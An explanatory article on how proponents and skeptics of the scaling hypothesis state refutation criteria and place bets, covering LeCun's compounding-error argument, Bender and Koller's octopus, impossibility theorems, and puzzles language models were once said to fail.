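# Stated refutation criteria and public bets on whether scaling reaches general AI

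## The scaling dispute and what a stated refutation criterion must contain

The scaling hypothesis is that existing methods, given more computation, more data and larger models, will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. The idea is older, but the modern dispute over it dates from May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than ten times larger than any previous neural network. By early 2025 investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the premise, according to *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025), one of its best-known critics.

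Both proponents and skeptics of scaling have occasionally said what would prove them wrong, and some have bet money on it. A refutation criterion is an observation that someone names in advance as evidence against their own view. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern (2020) complained that the experts who dismissed GPT-3 had never offered one, and asked them a question that proponents should also answer: "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?"

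### What the two sides claim

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it did not see in training. The scaling hypothesis builds on the measured finding that loss falls as a power law of the compute spent on training. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, give the general form as y = ax^k, where y is the loss, x the compute and k a negative exponent.

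For GPT-3, Gwern works with the fitted curve

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations a second for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of about 1.73. A thousand times as much compute would bring it to about 1.24. Each tenfold increase in compute, in other words, takes roughly a tenth off the loss.

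The hypothesis also needs a step from prediction to intelligence. Gwern's argument for it starts with the order in which a model learns. The model picks up letter frequencies, then spelling, then grammar, and these gains come easily. The remaining errors are rare, such as writing that ice cream in a freezer will melt, and a model can remove them only by getting causes, people and intentions right. A model that predicted text as well as humans do would therefore have to understand about as much as they do. Gwern adds that this could fail if the world doesn't hold enough text or if current architectures level off early. Gwern answered "I don't know" to the question of which abilities the next drop in loss would bring.

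The strong scaling hypothesis holds that scale is nearly sufficient for AGI, so once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train ever larger networks. The weak scaling hypothesis holds that scale is necessary and drives most of the progress, but that some further ideas are necessary too. Other writers attach the same labels to different claims. Gwern's "weak" hypothesis, a view Gwern attributes to DeepMind, is that researchers must first find the right algorithms, roughly one brain module at a time, and then scale each. For Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, the "weak" hypothesis is just the power law in the loss, and the "strong" one is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. Someone who reports that "the weak scaling hypothesis has held up" could mean any of these three weak versions.

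The main skeptical position is that the loss curves are real but do not lead to general intelligence. In *Breaking news*, Marcus argues that neural networks generalize within the space of their training examples but have considerable trouble beyond it. He adds that their need for data grows exponentially and will eventually exceed the supply. He concludes that AGI needs approaches that generalize better, and he favors neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* lists two rival approaches: world models, which learn how an environment behaves, and pure reinforcement learning, which learns by trial, error and reward.

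Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, does not fit neatly into either camp. Proponents of scaling often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform the alternatives. Yet Sutton has little faith in language models, and his position shows that one can believe in computation and still think the field is scaling the wrong thing. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel paraphrases the objection as saying that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and purpose-built practice environments to learn to use Excel, though he is not sure Sutton would put it this way.

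### Why the hypothesis has no direct test

The scaling hypothesis gives no date for AGI, so it is hard to refute by scaling further and seeing whether AGI arrives. As long as anyone can build a larger computer, a proponent can reply that the next tenfold increase in compute will bring AGI. Some individuals do give dates. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that he put 90 percent on a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. If that has not happened by 2036, it will count against his forecast but will not refute a slower version of the hypothesis.

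The parties also disagree on the goal. Some describe it as a "country of geniuses", and some companies have written different definitions of AGI into their charters and contracts. Even if everyone shared a definition, it would be hard to measure whether a system met it. Psychologists trust tests of human intelligence partly because people who do well on one tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests measure a common faculty. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that nobody has good reason to assume the same of language models, so an IQ score of 150 for GPT-4 may mean very little. Anyone who wants a test has to use a proxy, a measurable result that stands in for a claim nobody can measure directly.

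Rushing and Gomez-Lavin conclude that the power law is falsifiable, since loss either keeps falling on the curve or flattens, but that it is uninteresting on its own because people care about ability. They consider the claim about emerging abilities important but, as proponents usually state it, unfalsifiable, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. An apparent jump in ability can also be an artifact of how answers are scored. They cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who took arithmetic skills that seemed to appear suddenly in larger GPT models and rescored the answers by how many tokens were wrong instead of by all-or-nothing accuracy. The sudden jump disappeared. Proponents can make the claim about emerging abilities falsifiable by naming the ability and the model size beforehand.

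The hardest disagreement is over what "scaling" means. For several years it meant pre-training, in which developers train ever larger models to predict text. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and they adjust it based on a grader's score. They also use test-time compute, the computation a model does while answering, and connect models to tools.

Amodei counts reinforcement learning as scaling. He told Patel that he has held the same hypothesis since 2017, that clever techniques matter little and about seven ingredients matter a lot, including raw compute, the quantity and breadth of data, training time, and an objective that keeps working at any scale. He says reinforcement learning is showing the same steady gains that pre-training did, though Patel notes that no scaling law for it is publicly known. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which is mainly about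 the step beyond AGI, also counts test-time compute as scaling.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and once among the strongest believers in scale, defines scaling differently. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said he "wouldn't even call" reinforcement learning "scaling", and he doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. The Decoder (2025) reported his later clarification that current methods would keep improving but "something important" would still be missing, a phrase too vague for any test result to count against it.

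Marcus goes further in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), arguing that the large companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, while maintaining in public that scaling alone will work. Amodei can therefore count a success for Claude Code as evidence for scaling, while Marcus can count the same success as evidence against it. This is the problem of attribution, which is how to determine whether a result came from scale or from something else, such as search, tools or human guidance.

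### Five questions for any criterion

A criterion has to close these gaps in its own wording, and five questions show whether it does.

1. Is there a date? Without one, "not yet" is always an answer.
2. Is there an observable measure, such as a score or a finished task, that two people who disagree about AI would read the same way?
3. Who judges? If the speaker does, the speaker can also move the bar.
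4. Which result counts against whom? Many criteria work in one direction only. A machine that does the "impossible" task refutes the skeptic, while a machine that fails at it this year refutes nobody.
5. Does the result bear on scaling, or only on AI progress in general?

Two invented claims illustrate the difference. "Language models are hitting a wall and will never truly understand the world" is vague. A specific claim would be "If a developer retrains model M by the same method with 100 times the compute before the end of 2028, the new model will score below 50 percent, without tools, on 300 unpublished logic puzzles marked by a named university group. A score of 50 percent or more refutes my view that scale cannot supply this kind of reasoning. If nobody trains such a model, the claim is void."

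| Question | Vague claim | Sharp claim |
|---|---|---|
| Date | None; "never" has no deadline | End of 2028 |
| Measure | None; "truly understand" is open to any reading | Percentage of 300 puzzles |
| Judge | In practice, the speaker | The named group |
| Who loses | Nobody, whatever happens | The speaker, at 50 percent or more; below that, anyone who predicted a pass |
| Scaling or progress in general | Unclear | Scaling, since the method stays fixed and only compute changes |

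The sharp claim is precise, but it covers only one kind of puzzle. A score of 40 percent would only modestly weaken the strong scaling hypothesis, since a proponent could still hope for success after another tenfold increase in scale. The claim is also expensive to test, and few developers will spend a hundred times as much on an unchanged method to settle an argument. If the speaker drops the words "by the same method" and "without tools", the test becomes easy to run on whatever model comes out next, but it no longer isolates the effect of scale. Public benchmarks mostly have this trade-off, including the ARC puzzles, which became the best-known declared test in this dispute.

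### How far an outcome should move anyone

Even a sharp criterion rarely forces a person to abandon a theory, because a hypothesis yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the background conditions and much else. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point more than a century ago, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge, arguing that a person can keep any belief "come what may" by changing enough of the others.

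Explaining away a failed prediction is sometimes the right thing to do. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it didn't exist, and the orbit remained unexplained until Einstein. In the scaling dispute, a proponent whose model fails the puzzles can blame the prompt or the training data, and a skeptic can suspect that a model solved an "impossible" task only because the answers had leaked into its training data. Either may be right. But the astronomers could test their explanation by looking for the planet with a telescope, and an excuse in the scaling dispute deserves credit to the extent that someone can check it separately.

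An outcome that does not refute a hypothesis can still change how confident a reader should be in it. The reader multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds. This ratio is the probability of the outcome if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the outcome if the hypothesis is false.

If a reader gives the strong scaling hypothesis a 40 percent chance, or odds of 2 to 3, and an AI system then passes some benchmark before its deadline, the reader's confidence should rise by an amount that depends on what else could explain the pass. Say the reader thinks a pass was 80 percent likely if the hypothesis is true and 50 percent likely if it is false, since tools or a new algorithm could also have produced it. The ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and confidence rises from 40 to about 52 percent. If almost nothing except scale could produce a pass, so that the 50 percent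 becomes 10, the ratio is 8 and confidence rises to about 84 percent. The date, the measure and the judge are the same in both cases, and only the strength of the link between a pass and scale differs. A spectacular result may therefore justify only a small change in confidence.

### What a bet adds

People can make vague predictions without penalty, but to bet, they generally have to agree on a condition, a deadline and a method of resolution, meaning a way to decide whether the condition was met. Whoever is wrong then loses money. In Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), the economist Alex Tabarrok defended the election forecaster Nate Silver, whom the public editor of the *New York Times* had rebuked for offering one of his critics a bet. Tabarrok argued that a bet costs an insincere forecaster more than a sincere one, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief.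 Silver's model made Barack Obama the favourite at between 3 and 4 to 1, and Tabarrok added that at those odds Silver should have been happy to let a coin toss decide which side he took.

The stakes also carry a number. Someone who risks a stake s to win an opponent's stake t, and who wins with probability p, has an expected gain of p × t − (1 − p) × s. Setting this to zero gives the break-even probability:

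break-even probability = own stake / (own stake + opponent's stake)

Suppose Anna stakes $200 that an AI system will pass a certain exam by a certain date, and Ben stakes $600 that none will. Anna breaks even if the chance of a pass is 200/800, or 25 percent, so if both bet to make money, she thinks a pass is more likely than that and Ben thinks it is less likely. Anna may still expect to lose. If she puts the chance at 35 percent, the bet is a good one for her, and losing it would be poor evidence that she had misjudged the odds. Reports of who won a bet often leave out the stakes, but when these are as unequal as in Marcus's bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, readers need them to interpret the result.

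Stakes can also mislead. The economics blogger Noah Smith, quoted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, objected that the risk of a bet depends on everything else the bettor holds. An engineer whose salary depends on the AI boom might bet against AI progress as insurance, while expecting the boom to continue. Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* that most bets create an asset with no close equivalent in any market, so people can seldom offset them this neatly. He seems right about wagers of a few hundred dollars on an exam score. But that sum is also very little to someone whose company or reputation depends on the same question, and the published terms probably matter more to that person than the stake.

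## Arguments that language models cannot reach general intelligence in principle

Several researchers have argued that language models cannot reach general intelligence at any scale, but they have mostly not specified what kind of machine would prove them wrong. Impossibility claims should be the easiest kind to refute, because they need no deadline and a single counterexample is enough. The difficulty is agreeing on what would count as a counterexample.

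### LeCun's compounding-error argument

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. It starts from the fact that language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token at a time, each conditioned on the text so far.

1. Each new token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
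2. This probability is the same at every token and does not depend on earlier errors.
3. An answer that has left the set never gets back in.
4. An answer of n tokens is therefore correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows.

If each token has an independent 1 percent chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is correct about 37 percent of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004 percent of the time.

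| Error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun presented the argument at a New York University debate in March 2023. In posts reproduced in a Japanese web note, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that training can reduce e but denied that it can eliminate the problem. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and wrote on another slide that autoregressive models "can not approach human-level intelligence".

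LeCun was more careful in conversation. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from the same month, he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption", though he went on to say that the drift is exponential. By September 2025 the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, but his conclusion had not changed.

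### Do the premises hold?

Whether errors are independent matters less to LeCun's argument than the dispute over it suggests. If a single error ruins the answer, the chance of a fully correct answer is exactly the product of the terms (1 − e_t), where e_t is the chance of an error at token t when every earlier token is correct. This is true whether or not one error makes later errors more likely. LeCun's argument does depend on e_t not falling too fast as the answer gets longer. If e_t falls fast enough that its sum over all tokens is finite, the chance of a fully correct answer levels off above zero.

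Dependence between errors matters when someone estimates e by counting wrong tokens. Suppose a model averages ten errors per 1,000-token answer. If the errors are independent, only about one answer in 23,000 is error-free. If instead one answer in ten contains a hundred errors and the rest contain none, 90 percent are error-free. This example contradicts *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which applies the formula to puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and treats independence as the generous assumption because correlated errors "can only reduce" success.

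Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that tokens do not carry equal weight. They separate k "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

By one measurement, about 9 percent of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 such key tokens, with a 1 percent error rate on those and none on the others, it is right about 40 percent of the time. That is far more often than with a 1 percent error rate on every token, but nearly all of the improvement comes from assuming that the other 910 tokens are error-free. If the average error rate stays at 1 percent and all the errors fall on the key tokens, each key token fails 11 percent of the time and the answer is right less than 0.003 percent of the time. Concentrating the errors on key tokens therefore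 doesn't help unless the total risk also falls.

Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that k grows more slowly than the text. If k grows with the logarithm of n, the success rate declines only as a power of n, and if k stops growing, the success rate stops declining. This would defeat LeCun's argument, but it is a hypothesis. They concede that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. The 9 percent figure doesn't support the hypothesis, because a fixed share of the text grows in proportion to the text. At that share, a 10,000-token text would have 900 key tokens, and a 1 percent error rate on those tokens would reduce the success rate to about 0.01 percent.

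The premise that errors are permanent is the weakest. In the forum debate *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, Gwern answered LeCun by observing that "inner monologue works". A model that reasons in writing can detect and correct its earlier mistakes, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer. If a model repairs 99 percent of its errors, the effective e drops from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, and the chance of success at 1,000 tokens rises from 0.004 percent to about 90 percent.

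Repairing 99 percent of errors only postpones the problem, since the rest are still permanent, and at 100,000 tokens the chance of success is back below 0.005 percent. The decay disappears if the model can return to any mistake later and fix it. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, describes this as a process with two states, on track and off track, in which the model has some chance of recovering at every step. With a 1 percent chance of leaving the track and a 50 percent chance of getting back, a model is on track about 98 percent of the time, however long it runs. Miranda proposes testing whether the decaying curve or the level one better fits models that work with a strict checker, such as the proof checker Lean, but reports no results.

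A commenter called Razied gave a better version of LeCun's argument in the forum debate. A language model learns from text that people wrote, but when it answers, it must continue text that it partly wrote itself. In chess commentary, it may write that a queen was captured when it wasn't. Human commentary rarely contains such a mistake, so the model has trained on few examples of what should follow, and it continues as if the capture had happened. Razied shows that as the model's output gets longer, its probability under the distribution of human writing falls exponentially relative to that of human text. According to a reply in the thread, this happens with almost any two distributions over long sequences, and a text that no human would have written can still be true and sensible.

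Razied thought that fixing this would take a huge collection of models' mistakes with corrections, which nobody was likely ever to assemble. Reinforcement learning has since offered a way around this, because the model trains on its own attempts, including the mistakes. Some theoretical work still excludes recovery from mistakes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) scores an output by its distance from a reference text of the same length and assumes that later tokens never undo an error. Under that assumption, a model that writes a wrong figure and corrects it in the next line has still failed, so the result doesn't show whether models recover.

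### What happens on long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured how long models can work without a mistake. Each model had a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so it tests only the ability to keep carrying out simple steps.

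Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but Qwen3-32B, the best model in the test, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1 percent per turn, a model would complete 69 turns without an error in about half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer, but the error rate rose as the task went on.

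To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history that the models saw. When the history contained no mistakes, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers it contained, the worse they did. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and increasing model size did not eliminate it. This finding favors LeCun on the premise that matters most, because self-conditioning makes recovery harder.

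By contrast, Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. The researchers then looked for the longest sum each model could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning failed at four steps, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about 0.01 percent per step.

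These models are from 2025, and the task is artificial. Sinha and colleagues say that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also say that a model could in theory split a long sum into parts, which it can't do when each step depends on the one before. Still, the models are autoregressive, and they do what LeCun's third premise rules out.

The study also solves the formula for task length. With step accuracy p and no recovery, the length at which a model succeeds half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p). That gives 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy, 693 at 99.9 percent and 6,931 at 99.99 percent. Each of these improvements looks tiny on a short test but multiplies the length of task a model can finish by ten. Razied had noticed the same relation but considered the gain small, writing that halving the error rate "merely doubles" the length.

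Whether doubling is a poor return depends on how often it happens. Sinha and colleagues cite the evaluation organization METR, which found in 2025 that the length of software tasks that leading models complete in half of attempts was doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

Part of LeCun's argument still holds. A model stays reliable on longer tasks only if its rate of uncorrected errors falls in proportion to the length. The problem is worse if earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) illustrates this case with a risk at step t of q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the risk at a clean step and c is the influence of past errors. If q is 0.1 percent and c is 0.02, the risk at the hundredth step is 0.7 percent. The paper does not fit q or c to data.

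This is a good reason to give models checkers and tests, but it applies to anyone who carries out long chains of steps. People would also fail at long calculations if they never checked their work. It is therefore no reason to think that language models in particular must stop short of human level.

The formula is also incomplete as a refutation criterion, because LeCun gave no values for e or n. If a model writes a long and correct answer, a defender can conclude that e was smaller than people thought. The formula makes a testable prediction only once someone has measured success at one length and used it to predict success at another. LeCun's wording rules out more, since he said the problem was not fixable without a major redesign. He could reply that training a model to reason is a major redesign. Someone who shares Sutskever's view that reinforcement learning isn't scaling could likewise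 accept Sinha's results and remain skeptical of scaling.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a different argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), using a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

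The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a newly invented coconut catapult, it can simply reply with praise. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, and those intentions usually concern things outside language. Text supplies only the expressions, which they call form. They conclude that training on form alone cannot, even in principle, teach a system meaning.

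In Bender and Koller's story, a text-only system cannot give useful advice about a situation unlike anything it has read, so such advice would count against the story. They sent GPT-2 the story's message about a bear, and it failed to give useful advice. Success would not have refuted their thesis about meaning, because under their definition a system could say all the right things and still lack the connection between words and the world. The thesis implies a limit on AGI only if we also assume that no machine can match human intellectual work without meaning in this sense. Tests of ability are relevant to that assumption, and every new ability of a text-trained model makes it harder to defend.

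The main reply is that text contains more information about the world than the octopus story implies. Gwern argues that good prediction eventually requires getting causes right. Fridman suggested to LeCun that although people seldom explain gravity, they make jokes about knocked-over cups, and a reader could work out from enough of these jokes that cups fall. LeCun answered that most of what people learn as babies is absent from text because nobody needs to communicate what everyone already knows. Neither of them had a measurement of how much a model can learn from such indirect mentions.

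Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn meaning from data that connect language to something outside it. Models that train on images, or on whether the programs they write pass their tests, are no longer clear cases of learning from form alone. But *The AI Con* (2025), which Bender wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, still treats language models as systems that produce text without understanding it.

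### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue that no kind of AI can reach general intelligence. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. A reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* looked for the best technical book-length case against imminent, world-dooming AI and settled on theirs.

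Some critics argue that AGI, meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is impossible for mathematical reasons. They reason that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it operate inside a computer.

The conclusion follows only if a machine must model the brain to match what the brain does. Aircraft fly without modelling birds, and chess programs beat grandmasters without modelling anyone's nervous system. General intelligence may be different, but the brain's complexity alone does not show this. The question is pressing for language models because their developers fit them to what people write without trying to model how the brain produced it.

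Landgrebe and Smith argue in their book that no method will ever produce a machine with human-level intelligence. Smith also came close to stating what would prove them wrong. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), he said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." The argument would therefore fail if AGI arrived through more computing power and familiar mathematics. However, Landgrebe and Smith have not given a test by which they would agree that AGI had arrived.

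In 2020, Elon Musk forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. The university contrasted the book with this forecast and answered "not by 2025, not ever!" People could check Musk's forecast in 2025, but "not ever" has no such date, so evidence could settle the question only by refuting the claim. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the same core argument in a revised and expanded second edition, published after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. They also kept defending it in public, and NCOR Wiki's *Why Machines* lists interviews into 2025.

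### The intractability theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered a theorem, which is stronger than a philosophical argument. They imagine an engineer working under ideal conditions, who can use any learning method and draw as many examples of situations paired with human behavior as the method needs. The engineer has to find a program of limited size that behaves as a human might, but the program only has to do so somewhat more often than chance.

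Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even the engineer's task is intractable, meaning that the time it requires grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Their proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for this task would also give a fast method for a problem that complexity theorists believe has none.

Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a gap between the theorem and its interpretation. The introduction to the paper containing the theorem describes a distribution of human situations and behaviors, but the proof in the appendix allows any distribution that a program can sample from quickly. The proof therefore shows at most that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution, including ones built to be hard. It does not rule out learning human behavior, which is one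 particular distribution with a great deal of structure. Similarly, no known fast method finds the shortest route through every possible set of cities, but delivery companies still plan good routes.

The objection seems decisive against the theorem as a proof about AGI. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable, but he thinks proofs of this style face fundamental barriers. To repair this one, someone would have to define "human-like" behavior precisely and show that this behavior in particular is hard to learn, even for real learning systems, which favor some patterns over others.

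Read as a prediction, the theorem implies that no one can obtain human-level behavior through learning in a feasible amount of time. Van Rooij and colleagues add that AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". This makes the prediction harder to refute, because they could call an apparent counterexample a very good decoy. Critics can still refute the theorem by finding a fault in the proof or in how van Rooij and colleagues interpret the result, and Guerzhoy's reply takes this approach.

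### LeCun's position in late 2026

In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made in collaboration with the company's model Claude, and Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun's Harvard slides had listed mathematics among the things autoregressive models were not good for. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his November 22 reply, in which he described Musk's superintelligence as "rather strange" because there were still no fully self-driving cars, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and no robots that come close to an 8-year-old. He mentioned neither the proof nor accumulating errors.

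A week later the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reported on an undated interview clip in which LeCun says that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He argues that nearly all the public text on the internet comes to about 100 terabytes, and that a four-year-old's optic nerves have carried about as much data, at 2 megabytes a second over some 16,000 waking hours.

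In LeCun's 2024 slides, the same comparison gave the child 50 times as much data as the language model. Training sets had since grown two- to threefold in tokens, and LeCun now counted three bytes per token instead of two. He had also cut his estimate of the optic nerve's capacity from 20 megabytes a second to 2. These changes nearly eliminated the gap he had used as evidence, but he did not change his conclusion. He can still say that a model's training text contains no more data than a toddler takes in by sight, but the size of the gap was evidently never a criterion on which he would have changed his mind.

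"Text alone will never be enough" is a claim of impossibility, but a much narrower one than the 2024 claim about autoregressive models. It rules out little that the leading developers are attempting, since they also train on images and use reinforcement learning. The 2024 claim would rule out a model that learned from video but still produced its output token by token, while the claim about text would not.

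LeCun's other statements concern the best route to AGI. In the 2025 seminar slides, he advised anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports from a July conference that he considers them a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI. His advice could be sound even if language models eventually reached AGI less efficiently, although "dead end" suggests that they cannot reach it. One would test the advice by comparing the two approaches, for instance by checking whether a world model acquires some ability with far less data than a language model needs.

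When Fridman asked whether a language model could plan a trip from New York to Paris, LeCun said that one might if it were trained for the purpose: "I can't say that an LLM cannot do this." He ruled out the part that words can't describe, such as the muscle movements involved in standing up from a chair.

The strongest evidence against him would therefore be a physical feat by a system built around a language model, such as learning to drive in about 20 hours or clearing a dinner table at the first attempt. He has used both examples since at least 2024 to show what machines lack, but he has set no deadline and has not said that such a system would change his mind. If one appeared, he could still attribute its success to whatever its developers had added to the language model.

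## Specific tasks that language models were said to be unable to do

Some critics of language models have named specific questions or puzzles that the models could not solve. Anyone with access to the next model can repeat such a test, and later models solved most of the named tasks within about two years. Each pass raised a new dispute, because publishing a question may also put it and its answer into the training data of later models.

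### An object on a table

LeCun gave the best-known example in *Yann LeCun*, a January 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explained this, so even a "GPT 5000" that learned only from text would never know it. He compared learning common sense from text to Cyc, a decades-long project to write down everyday facts by hand in the hope that common sense would emerge, and called it basically hopeless.

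This criterion is unusually clear because a single text-trained model that answers correctly would refute the claim, and anyone can judge the answer. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, answered such questions easily, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024).

The interview transcript itself explains the example, so a later model could have learned the answer from it. That is unlikely for GPT-4, because OpenAI gave September 2021 as the cutoff for the vast majority of its pre-training data. LeCun could more plausibly object that OpenAI built GPT-4 to accept images as well as text, but later text-only models, such as DeepSeek-R1, also answer the question correctly.

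In March 2023 LeCun posed a harder mechanical problem, in which seven gears form a closed ring, each meshing with both its neighbours. He asked which way gear 7 turns if gear 3 turns clockwise. Neighbouring gears must turn in opposite directions, which is impossible in a ring with an odd number of gears, so none can move. GPT-4 missed this at first, but it answered correctly when one user added to the prompt that the question came from Yann LeCun and that he doubted the power of such AIs. In January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*, LeCun still saw "absolutely no way" for autoregressive language models to reach human intelligence.

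In 2024, leading models still failed a puzzle similar to the table question. Freethink published a puzzle in which a one-armed man puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate, turns the plate upside down several times to inspect it, and then counts the vegetables that remain on top. The answer is zero because they have all fallen off, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally answered one or two. The article predicted that developers would soon train on its exact text.

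The puzzle comes from SimpleBench, a collection of trick questions kept mostly private to prevent the answers from leaking. The best model score rose from 42 percent in autumn 2024 to 76 percent in November 2025, while a small group of people scored 84 percent. Since few questions were public, leaked answers can't explain much of the rise. The early failures also suggest that models found it easier to know what happens to an object on a moving surface than to notice, among distracting details, that this knowledge applied.

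### GPT-2's sums and bears

The appendices to Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* contain two small experiments from December 2019. In one, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and printed the first five continuations. Four gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five), and one turned into a story without giving an answer. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was beyond "the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". By a pure LM they meant any system that learns only to predict strings.

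The claim about any pure language model had failed before they presented the paper in July 2020. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, published that May, reports that the model got every two-digit addition in the test right after a few worked examples in the prompt. It got about 80 percent of three-digit additions right, about a quarter of four-digit ones and fewer than a tenth of five-digit ones. OpenAI also searched the training data for the three-digit test problems and found less than 1 percent of them, so GPT-3 had not simply memorized the answers. However, people who have learned to add at school can still do it with five-digit numbers.

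In the other experiment, GPT-2 had to continue a survivalist's advice to a person facing a bear while armed only with sticks. One continuation recommended punching the bear and running to the store, and another was "#YouCanDoIt" followed by a police report. A third recommended holding the sticks overhead, which is close to what park rangers advise, but added that this would stop the person's heart.

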